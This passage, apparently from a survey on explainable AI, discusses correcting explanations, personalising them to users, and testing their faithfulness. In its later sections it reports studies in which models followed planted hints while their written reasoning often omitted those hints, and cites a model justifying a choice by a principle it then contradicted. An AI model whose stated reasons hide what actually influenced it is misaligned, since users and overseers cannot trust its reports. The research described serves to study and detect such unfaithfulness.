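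Explanations also led to more varied corrections. People who saw only the prediction mostly commented on the person's job, whereas those who saw the explanation commented on many features, often to say that one had too much weight. They usually mentioned one feature at a time. They rated the explanations lower when the model was wrong, so even a simple rating could give a system useful information.

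The order in which people see a model's mistakes could matter too. Earlier experiments had suggested that people who see correct outputs first come to rely on a model too much, and that letting people correct a model lowers their trust in it. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested order effects with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

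In the first experiment, the classifier's boxes were right 60% of the time for every participant, but some participants saw most of the errors early and others saw them late. In all conditions, people's own boxes covered about 76% of the true face area on average. When the photograph was difficult and the classifier's box was wrong, people who had seen most errors early kept slightly less of the classifier's box (19% overlap, compared with 24% for the other groups). In the second experiment, participants believed that the classifier had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second, and only a very small effect on the quality of their corrections.

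This is fairly reassuring about order. The difficulty of the photograph mattered much more. In the first experiment, people covered 88% of the face in easy photographs but only 62% in hard ones. However, the classifier was fictitious, so people's corrections changed nothing. The task also differs from judging the weight of a feature, because a face has a definite position that anyone can check.

### When the displayed reason is false

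EluciDebug can show its true reasons because its classifier is simple enough to display almost directly. Kulesza and colleagues hold as a principle that an explanation should not describe the model as simpler than it is. CAIPI's explainer only approximates the classifier, so its explanations can be false, and users who correct a false explanation are correcting something the classifier didn't do.

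Ross and colleagues, for example, joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours. Each of the 100 combined examples had four flower features and 30 tumour features, and both sets helped to predict its class. A network trained on them was 92% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 81% when the flower features were missing from the test data, so it had been relying on them. Yet LIME identified only one feature as important, a tumour measurement.

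Suppose a doctor wants to use this network on real patients, who come without flower measurements. LIME's explanation cites a tumour measurement, which looks medically sensible, so she accepts it and the network goes on relying on the flowers. If she instead doubts the tumour measurement and marks it as irrelevant, CAIPI would add copies in which it varies, or the penalty would reduce the network's sensitivity to it. The network would then lose some genuine evidence about tumours and might rely even more on the flowers. A test on similar data would probably not reveal this, because the flower measurements would still be there.

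The outcome is different if the doctor sees how sensitive the network is to each feature, because in this case those sensitivities did reveal the flowers. After Ross and colleagues marked the four flower features and retrained the network with the penalty, it was almost equally accurate with and without them.

Sensitivity can mislead too, because it describes only the effect of small changes. Ross and colleagues note that it can be close to zero when the model is far from changing its answer, even for a feature that matters. LIME can also explain the same prediction differently each time it runs. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that appeared most often, which makes the explanation more stable but not necessarily true.

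Users are unlikely to notice a false explanation by themselves. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions three times, changing only the explanations, which highlighted pixels. Without explanations, 35% believed the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the highlighted pixels came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they didn't. The students could tell these cases apart only by the highlighting, so a false explanation that highlighted the right pixels would presumably have convinced them just as well.

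## Fitting an explanation to the person who reads it

Marta needs a spoken explanation instead of a heat map, which is an easy case for personalising. Researchers disagree about whether systems should also adapt their explanations to subtler differences, such as whether a reader enjoys or avoids hard thinking.

### What can vary

Suppose Marta asks why the app called her coffee grinder a pepper mill. The answer can include one or several facts, such as the wooden body or the hidden crank. It can use numbers ("the wooden body raised the score by 30 points"), an example ("it looks like this pepper mill") or ordinary prose. It can also be a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have altered the output ("with the crank in view, the label would have been coffee grinder"). The wording can be technical or plain. The app can explain every label immediately or wait until she asks.

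*Personalising Explanations and Explaining Personalisation* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà) lists similar choices for robots and adds the order in which a robot gives several explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) notes that most explanations are still static, so a reader who gets the wrong version usually can't ask for another.

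The basic argument for personalising explanations is that people react differently to the same one. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) collect several examples in *Toward Personalized XAI*. In a study of film recommendations, 86% of users liked having explanations and 14% didn't. In another, of a program that suggested changes to its own interface, 60% appreciated the explanations, while others found them obvious or unnecessary. In a third, of an assistant for a decision game, explanations helped only players who rated their own ability as low. These examples show that people differ in whether they want or benefit from an explanation. Working out which version suits which person is harder, and the system needs a user model to do it.

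### What the system knows about the reader

A system can fit an explanation to at least six things about a person, and each can mislead it.

| Fitted to | How the system finds out | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The user picks "doctor" or "patient" at the start | People in the same role differ |
| Expertise | A self-rating, a test or past use | People misjudge what they understand |
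| Goal | The user's question | "Why a pepper mill?" may mean "Why not a grinder?" or "Why not a salt mill?" |
| Personality | A questionnaire, or a guess from clicks and eye movements | The guess may be wrong, or the trait irrelevant |
| Stated preference | Ratings, or requests such as "shorter, please" | People may like a version that doesn't help them |
| Performance | The user's mistakes with each version | The system needs the right answers, and a few mistakes may be chance |

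Self-ratings can be almost useless for measuring understanding. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people how well they understood a classifier and then tested them on it. The correlation between their ratings and their test scores was 0.01.

Few people would fill in a personality questionnaire before using an app, so some researchers try to infer traits from behaviour. In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues report early results on classifying people as "high" or "low" on each trait. Eye movements predicted reading proficiency with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds. Records of people's actions predicted conscientiousness (the tendency to be diligent and organised) with 85% accuracy after about two minutes. Accuracy for need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) reached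 67% only when the task was nearly over.

Errors like these cancel much of the possible benefit. If the right version helps a reader as much as the wrong one harms them, a system that classifies readers with accuracy *a* achieves a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 of the full benefit. That is 70% at an accuracy of 85%, but only about a third at 67%.

A reader's needs can also change within a day. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics engineer who finds an explanation suitable in one session but tiring late in a shift. The paper's system, COMPASS, combines the user's role with estimates of two hidden states, attention and understanding, and chooses the tone, detail and structure it predicts the user will accept. Acceptance is a risky target, though, because a reader may accept an explanation without understanding it.

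Love and colleagues suggest partly remedying a wrong user model by explaining the personalisation too. A robot that recommends exercising now could add that the recommendation assumes the user prefers mornings, and that it would otherwise have suggested the evening. The user can then correct the assumption if it is wrong.

### Fitting by role

The user's role is the least controversial basis for personalising explanations. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred the less detailed explanations and clinicians the more detailed ones.

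ProfileXAI, a system that Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) present in *ProfileXAI*, writes for three kinds of reader. Machine-learning engineers get technical details and raw output, experts in the subject get the terms of their own field, and non-technical users get plain language with examples. The system draws on three explainers:

- SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly.
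- LIME, the explainer in CAIPI, approximates the classifier with a simple model.
- Anchor looks for an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

For each case, ProfileXAI runs all three explainers and picks one by numerical criteria. It then retrieves relevant passages from documents about the subject. A language model turns the explainer's output and these passages into prose, with wording and detail suited to the reader's role. The reader can then ask further questions.

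Corrales and colleagues tested the system on medical data about heart disease and thyroid cancer. Anchor's explanations were the simplest, using about four features on average, compared with about five for LIME and eight for SHAP. A language model playing the readers rated their satisfaction. SHAP scored highest, with 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5 on the two datasets, but the other two methods were at most 0.3 behind. In Gröner and Chiou's study of edited summaries, simulated users behaved quite differently from people, so these scores are poor evidence that a real patient or doctor would be satisfied, let alone understand more.

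### Traits that mattered to students

The best-known evidence for personalising by individual traits comes from a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, puzzles in which every value must obey a set of rules. The program gives a hint when it predicts that a student is learning poorly. Conati and colleagues added six pages that explain why the student got the hint and how the program chose it.

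The study included 72 students, of whom 47 received at least one hint. Thirty of these could open explanations of the hints, and 17 had a version without them. Six of the 30 never opened one, so the main comparison was between the remaining 24 and the 17. The two groups learned about equally well, making 49% and 45% of the improvement still possible after a first test. Students who had read explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful. This comparison may make the explanations look more effective than they were, because some of the six excluded students hadn't wanted the hints, while any such students in the other group were still counted.

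The researchers measured 11 traits and abilities, and three of them mattered:

- **Need for cognition.** Students who scored higher spent more time looking at the explanations. The trait accounted for about 28% of the variation in viewing time.
- **Conscientiousness.** Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without, and more conscientious students less. This interaction accounted for about 11% of the variation in learning that the rest of the analysis left unexplained.
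- **Reading proficiency.** Explanations made the hints less confusing for good readers and more confusing for weaker ones, probably because the pages contained so much text.

The result for conscientiousness is weaker than it looks. Its p-value was 0.035, so a result at least this strong would occur 3.5% of the time if the trait made no difference. But Conati and colleagues tested 11 traits separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur about 32% of the time. They acknowledge their small sample and call their findings initial.

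Bahel and colleagues then tested a personalised version on students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness, and who might therefore skip explanations that would help them. The six pages stayed the same, but the first now opened beside each hint, whereas students using the original version had to click a button. If students closed the page within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading.

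The 20 students with the personalised version looked at explanations for 34 seconds per hint on average, compared with 7 seconds for the 16 with the original. They achieved 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the other group. The message probably contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the page anyway. Students tended to find the personalised version more confusing and distracting, although these differences weren't statistically significant.

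The gap in learning was 2.88 standard deviations, which is extraordinary for the effect of opening a page automatically. In the earlier study, having explanations had made almost no difference on average. The follow-up included only students whom explanations seemed most likely to help, but the result still needs repeating with more people. The study also had no students with high scores on the two traits. Opening the page automatically might have helped them just as much, in which case the program should do it for everyone, regardless of personality.

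### The form people like and the form that helps

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2024), Silva, Schrum and colleagues measured preference and performance separately. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven-block city. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and explained why. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise these by a flaw in their explanations, such as a reference to the weather.

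In the first study, 30 people used three forms of explanation: a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, and a decision tree. They liked sentences best and trees least. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with pictures. Trees took the longest to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. People didn't appear to do better with the form they preferred, but the study may have been too small to show a difference.

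Silva and colleagues therefore designed a car that weighs what a driver likes against what helps. For each form, it counts good and bad experiences, n₊ and n₋, out of n in total, and computes

score = −(n₋ × n/n₊) / m

where m is the number of forms with at least one bad experience. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities of showing each form. The car does this twice. Counting wrong turns as bad gives the probabilities d_T, and counting requests not to see a form again gives d_P. It then blends them:

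d = λd_P + (1 − λ)d_T

A neural network predicts the driver's next turn. If it predicts the right turn, λ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus that turn's probability. The car therefore gives the explanation the driver prefers when a mistake is unlikely, and the one that has worked when a mistake is likely.

Suppose a driver has seen each form ten times. She made one wrong turn with sentences, four with pictures and two with trees, but she rejected sentences four times, pictures once and trees three times. Based on her mistakes alone, the car should show a sentence 56% of the time and a picture 9%. Based on her rejections alone, it should show a sentence 10% of the time and a picture 66%. With λ at 0.8, the car shows a sentence 20% of the time and a picture 55%. With λ at 0.2, those figures are 47% and 20%.

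In the second study, 60 people each compared this balanced strategy with one of four others, an average of 15 per comparison. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced strategy than when the car followed only their preferences or chose the form at random. While driving, people gave more positive feedback to the car that followed only their preferences, but afterwards they seemed to feel it had suited them less well.

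However, the balanced strategy did not differ significantly from giving everyone sentences, or from considering only performance. Silva and colleagues argue that it is still useful because a designer often doesn't know in advance which form is best. That is reasonable, but with so few people per comparison, the result doesn't show that the strategies are equally good. The method also requires the correct turn as an input, and an ordinary system with that information could correct its advice instead.

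### The "rabbit hole"

Nimmo and colleagues ask whether research on individual traits is heading down a "rabbit hole". Their 149 participants, aged 18 to 67, spent up to 20 minutes checking a classifier that labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, in which LIME highlighted the ten most important words and a bar chart showed their weights. The researchers recorded age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. They then tested how well these predicted participants' engagement, trust, perceived understanding of the system, and score on a test of actual understanding.

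Only age and openness to new experience clearly predicted actual understanding, and nothing clearly predicted any other outcome. Together with the other four personality traits, they explained 11% of the variation in scores. Scores, out of 15, were 0.055 points lower for each extra year of age and 0.47 points lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale. A 40-year age difference corresponds to 2.2 points, which isn't trivial. The result for openness is harder to interpret, because the ten-question personality test measures that trait less reliably.

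Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different. They suspect that researchers study traits partly because recruitment platforms make trait data easy to collect. A designer who knows that older people scored lower still doesn't know what would help them. Nimmo and colleagues recommend starting with larger groups whose needs differ more obviously, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators.

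### Whether the two sides measured the same thing

Nimmo and colleagues measured whether people's traits predict how well they do with a single type of explanation, and found that they mostly didn't. But personalising depends on whether different people do best with different versions. The invented test scores below show how these two questions can have different answers.

| Case | Reader X, version A | Reader X, version B | Reader Y, version A | Reader Y, version B |
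|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

In case 1, the difference between the readers strongly predicts their scores, but both do better with version B, so everyone should get B. In case 2, a study that used only version A would find no difference between X and Y, even though X should get B and Y should get A. A trait that predicted nothing in the toxic-comment study could therefore still be useful for choosing an explanation, and the effect of age in that study does not justify giving older people a different one.

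Conati and colleagues came closer to the right question by testing whether users' traits changed the effect of having an explanation. But they compared giving an explanation with giving none, which can show who should get one but not which version. Bahel and colleagues compared two versions, but only among students with low scores. A decisive study would give both versions to students with low scores and students with high scores.

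The studies also measured different traits and set different tasks. Nimmo and colleagues didn't measure need for cognition or reading proficiency, and they say they couldn't make a direct comparison with the tutoring study because their analysis was different. Learning an algorithm for an hour or more is more demanding than checking comments for 20 minutes.

Even where a trait matters, its effect may depend on how the explanation is shown. In a study of music recommendations that Conati, Verbert and colleagues describe, 71 people made playlists with and without explanations, which they had to open themselves. Those with a low need for cognition felt more confident about their playlists when they had explanations. This effect disappeared in a follow-up study that kept the explanations visible all the time, so showing them to everyone may have removed the reason to personalise them.

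### The same sentences in a personal order

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, November 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changed only the order of the sentences in an explanation. First, 122 people read about four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a cleaning service, and wrote down how they interpreted each one. Every offer came with six kinds of information, including price, travel and availability. Software then estimated which kinds each person's texts emphasised most.

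Later, the same people saw recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with six sentences of explanation. Each person saw one explanation in each of four orders. For the personal order, the system began with the kinds of information that the person had emphasised. It also put the two kinds that the person had most often mentioned in the same sentence next to each other, although this changed only 28 of the 122 orders. After each explanation disappeared, the person answered two questions about it.

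| Basis of the order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier texts | 86.5% |
| Another participant's texts | 66.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% |
| A language model that knew the reader's profile | 73.0% |

The system used the same rule to produce the personal order and the other participant's order, changing only whose texts it used, so the advantage seems to come from fitting the order to the individual. People spent about the same time on all four versions. They were no more likely to accept the recommendation when it came in their own order (39% said yes, compared with 41% to 46% for the others), so the personal order improved their answers without making the recommendation more persuasive.

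A gain of 20 percentage points from reordering six sentences is surprisingly large, and it was measured with only eight questions, which tested memory as well as understanding. The study used Mistral 7B, a small language model, and a stronger one might choose better orders. The study also didn't include an order based on what people said mattered to them, though that information would have been much easier to obtain than four written texts.

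Unlike a personality profile, this user model records how a person handled similar information before, much as the car in Silva and colleagues' work records which explanations led to mistakes. But the sentences in Munduku and Negre's study described the recommended events, not how a model had reached its recommendation, so the study doesn't show that a personal order would help Marta understand why her app relied on the tiles.

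## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation of why Marta's app said "kettle" may reach her in three stages. An explainer estimates how much each part of the photograph counted, a language model turns the estimates into a sentence that suits her, and she forms an idea of when she can trust the app. Each stage can add its own error:

- The text can misstate the explainer's output. The explainer gives most of the credit to the wall tiles, but the sentence mentions only the spout.
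- The explainer can misstate the model's behaviour. It gives most of the credit to the spout, and the sentence repeats this accurately, but covering the spout leaves the label unchanged.
- The reader can misunderstand. Marta hears that the tiles counted most, takes this as a remark about the picture, and still expects the app to recognise the kettle on the table.

Software can check the text against the explainer's output, but checking the explainer takes experiments on the model, and checking the reader's understanding takes experiments on people. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing the explainer's faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without users. If the explainer passes and Marta later misjudges the app, the developers will know that the explainer wasn't at fault.

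When a chatbot explains its own answer, there is usually no separate explainer, so testers have to compare the explanation directly with how the model behaves.

### Why reading an explanation isn't enough

A person can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People who rate explanations are therefore rating plausibility.

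An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with the output. Drivers in Silva and colleagues' study could likewise spot bad suggestions by a flaw in the explanation, so the study measured usefulness, not faithfulness.

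Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find an input for which it is wrong. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. An explainer could then be faithful enough for film reviews but not for medical questions.

Faithfulness also differs from factual accuracy. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) uses the term "broad truthfulness" for explanations that are both factual and faithful. Suppose a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it, but the explanation says the film was chosen for its spy hero. The explanation is factual, because the film does have a spy hero, but it is unfaithful, because the system did not use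 the plot. Now suppose another system does compare the content of films, and recommends the same film because it is "also in Paris", like *Casino Royale*. This explanation gives the kind of reason the system uses, but gets the fact wrong.

### Removing parts of the input

If an explanation gives a feature a lot of credit, removing that feature should change the output a lot. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this idea into a measure called infidelity:

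infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the model, x is its input, and φ lists the credit the explanation gives each feature. I is the amount the tester removes from each feature. The product I·φ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. E is the average over all the removals the tester tries, and a perfect explanation scores 0.

Suppose a model computes 2*a* + *b*, and both inputs are 1, so the output is 3. Two explanations give *b* no credit, but one credits *a* with 2 and the other credits it with 3.

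| What the tester removes | Actual drop | Squared error with credits 2 and 0 | Squared error with credits 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the tester removes one input at a time, the first explanation has a mean infidelity of 0.5 and the second has 1. If the tester only removes both inputs together, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the worse explanation gets a perfect score. Credits of 2 and 1 would score 0 whichever inputs were removed.

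The tester also has to decide what to put in place of a removed input. The table uses zero, but if b is normally 1, the tester might use 1 instead, which changes nothing. With single removals, the explanation with credits 2 and 0 then has an infidelity of 0, although it ignores b. Ignoring b isn't necessarily a mistake, because b doesn't explain how this input differs from a normal one, though it does explain how the output differs from what it would be with b at zero.

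Photographs make this harder. Yeh and colleagues note that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information, because the surrounding pixels show almost the same thing. They therefore remove whole squares. But if a tester covers Marta's tiles with a grey square, the model receives a picture unlike any in its training data, and the label may change because of the square rather than because the tiles are gone.

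The choice of removals can determine which explainer scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explainers each have the lowest possible infidelity for a particular kind of removal. An explainer that reports the model's sensitivity to each feature scores best when the changes are tiny, while the credits that SHAP computes score best under a certain way of removing groups of features. A developer who tests an explainer only with the removals it was built for will therefore get a good result.

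### When the tests disagree

Two other common tests use only the set of features that an explanation picks out. Sufficiency measures how much the model's output falls when the tester deletes everything except those features, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the tester deletes only those features, so a large fall is good.

Suppose an app outputs "kettle" whenever it detects either the kettle's shape or the tiles, and the explanation includes only the shape. The app still outputs "kettle" when given the shape alone, so the explanation gets the best possible score for sufficiency. The app also outputs "kettle" when the shape is removed, because the tiles are still there, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness.

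Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that the tests differ because "accurately reflects the model" leaves several choices open, including how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. The tester has to make these choices and justify them.

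Sufficiency is probably the better test for Marta, because she wants to know whether the app will recognise the kettle away from the wall. An engineer looking for everything the app relies on would learn more from comprehensiveness.

When American lenders refuse credit, they must send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues applied their approach to these notices by examining a US bank's proposed procedure, which picks the list of reasons with the highest average contribution to the decision. The form and purpose of the notice justified some of the choices in the procedure but left others open. To defend its explanations, a lender therefore has to justify its faithfulness test as well as report a good score.

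### Predicting the model's next answer

A prediction test measures whether seeing a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related input. If a model rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high and gives the patient's age as the reason, the observer should be better at predicting its answer for a similar but younger patient.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 language models this way in February 2026, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In the medical and business data, both cases in a pair came from the original dataset and differed in at most two features, so these pairs contained no artificial combinations of features. Five language models, including four of the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the tested model's answer to it,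 then predicted that model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The largest possible improvement was 27.5 points, so the gain was 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. A negative gain would mean that the explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

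| Model that explained its answers | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive average gain, from 11% to 37%. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better. Part of the remaining error came from models answering the same question differently on different occasions, which no explanation can predict. But this inconsistency doesn't account for most of the error, since an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%.

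Despite the average gains, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where it was negative for every Gemma 3 model and for the two smallest Qwen models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

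### Whether models know something special about themselves

A positive gain doesn't prove that a model is reporting its own reasoning, because any sensible explanation might help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family.

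Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems a fair reading, since the difference is consistent, but the knowledge adds little, because another model's explanations provided about nine tenths of the gain. Most models probably weigh a patient's age and chest pain in similar ways, so one model's reasons are a good guess at another's.

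Some of the gain also came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it.

The best observers therefore had less to gain, and explanations improved the accuracy of the two strongest by about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found the same pattern with yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. They also helped human participants predict GPT-4's answers. The size of the improvement depended heavily on how Hong and Roth had altered the original questions, so prediction tests have a problem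 similar to choosing what to remove.

### Where models misjudge themselves

Language models do much worse when they have to specify exactly what would change their answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. Each model then gave a counterfactual, an altered input meant to reverse its prediction. The datasets had few enough possible inputs that the researchers could run each model on all of them and find exactly where its answer changed.

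With no limit on how much the models could change, their counterfactuals nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. A refused loan applicant would similarly learn little from being told that a millionaire would have got the loan.

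When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of counterfactuals that reversed it fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of counterfactuals made exactly the smallest change needed.

The models seem not to have considered what they themselves would answer. In 30 samples of written reasoning from one DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so. Telling that model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, because the reasoning models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly. Unstable answers don't explain them either, because 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of its task.

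### Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may make a separate explanation unnecessary if the reasoning is faithful. The usual test is to plant a hint, which Anthropic compares to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. The tester asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the hint changes the model's answer, the written reasoning should mention the hint.

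In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of mentioning the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When a user's suggested answer had changed the result, the models' reasoning mentioned the suggestion only 54% of the time.

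These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 88% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. A user who reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of these influences, even when the model had mentioned them in its reasoning.

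### How both results can be true

Prediction tests show that models' explanations are informative, but tests with counterfactuals and hints show that these explanations are often wrong or incomplete. The results do not contradict each other because the tests require different kinds of knowledge.

Suppose a model calls a patient's risk high whenever their blood pressure is above 128, and low otherwise. For a patient at 135, it cites blood pressure as the reason. An observer who reads this will correctly predict "low" for a similar patient at 112. But if asked for the smallest change that would make the patient's risk low, the model may answer 130, which is still above the threshold. Its explanation gives the right feature and direction, which is enough for many predictions, but doesn't locate the threshold.

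Hint tests look for an influence that the tester has added and that a good explanation of the subject wouldn't normally mention. The patient records in the prediction tests contained no such hints. A model can describe quite well how it weighs blood pressure and still leave out that it followed a user's suggestion.

A hint may also need very little reasoning to take effect. In the online discussion *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one commenter argues that the hint tests expose unfaithfulness only where the hidden part of the reasoning is minimal, so they are weaker evidence about the value of reading a model's reasoning in general. That seems right for problems the model can solve only by writing out the steps, but it is less reassuring for personalisation, because a saved profile can work much like a hint. If Marta's assistant recommends a film because its notes mention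 her love of Italy, it can give a good explanation about the plot without mentioning the notes. A developer can test for this by deleting the notes and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the developer can then check whether the original explanation mentioned them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that hint tests become less informative as newer models stop following the hints. They acknowledge that their own test covers ordinary situations, in which a model has no clear incentive to hide its reasons. Both kinds of test are worth running because neither would reliably find the failures the other is designed to detect.

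### How correct an explanation has to be to help people

A faithful explanation is useful only if people learn something from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* in March 2026 with 200 people, using explanations whose correctness the researchers could control exactly.

Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Each line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted the part of the line that had supposedly determined the AI's choice. For a quarter of the participants, it covered exactly the right part. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was right. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it, where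 guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the heat map | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly worse with heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a 15-point drop to a slight improvement. Baer and colleagues suggest that explanations stop helping below some threshold. But a steady decline to chance would look much the same, because people's accuracy with the 70% maps was already so close to guessing that it had little room to fall further.

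Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others did no better than chance. The heat maps showed where to look, but people still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. If so, a developer who tests Marta only by asking her to describe how the app works could underestimate her understanding.

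Asking her whether she understands would be even less reliable. In the groups with 70% and 55% correct heat maps, about four in ten people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guessing. People's ratings of the explanations were related to the accuracy of their predictions only when the heat maps were fully correct.

The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether a map that is 70% correct is useless or worse than none. The AI was also simulated and always right, so a correct heat map always pointed to a sensible reason. With Marta's kettle, though, a correct explanation would point to the wall tiles, and people might dismiss it because it looks wrong.

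## Adapting an explanation without making it false

If people dismiss a true explanation because it mentions wall tiles, a designer may be tempted to mention the spout instead, which would make the explanation false. An adapted explanation can also mislead people even when every sentence in it is true.

Suppose Marta applies for a loan. The lender's model gives a typical applicant 70 points, and the lender approves anyone with at least 60. Marta gets 32, which is 38 points below the typical score. An explainer correctly divides those 38 points among three features.

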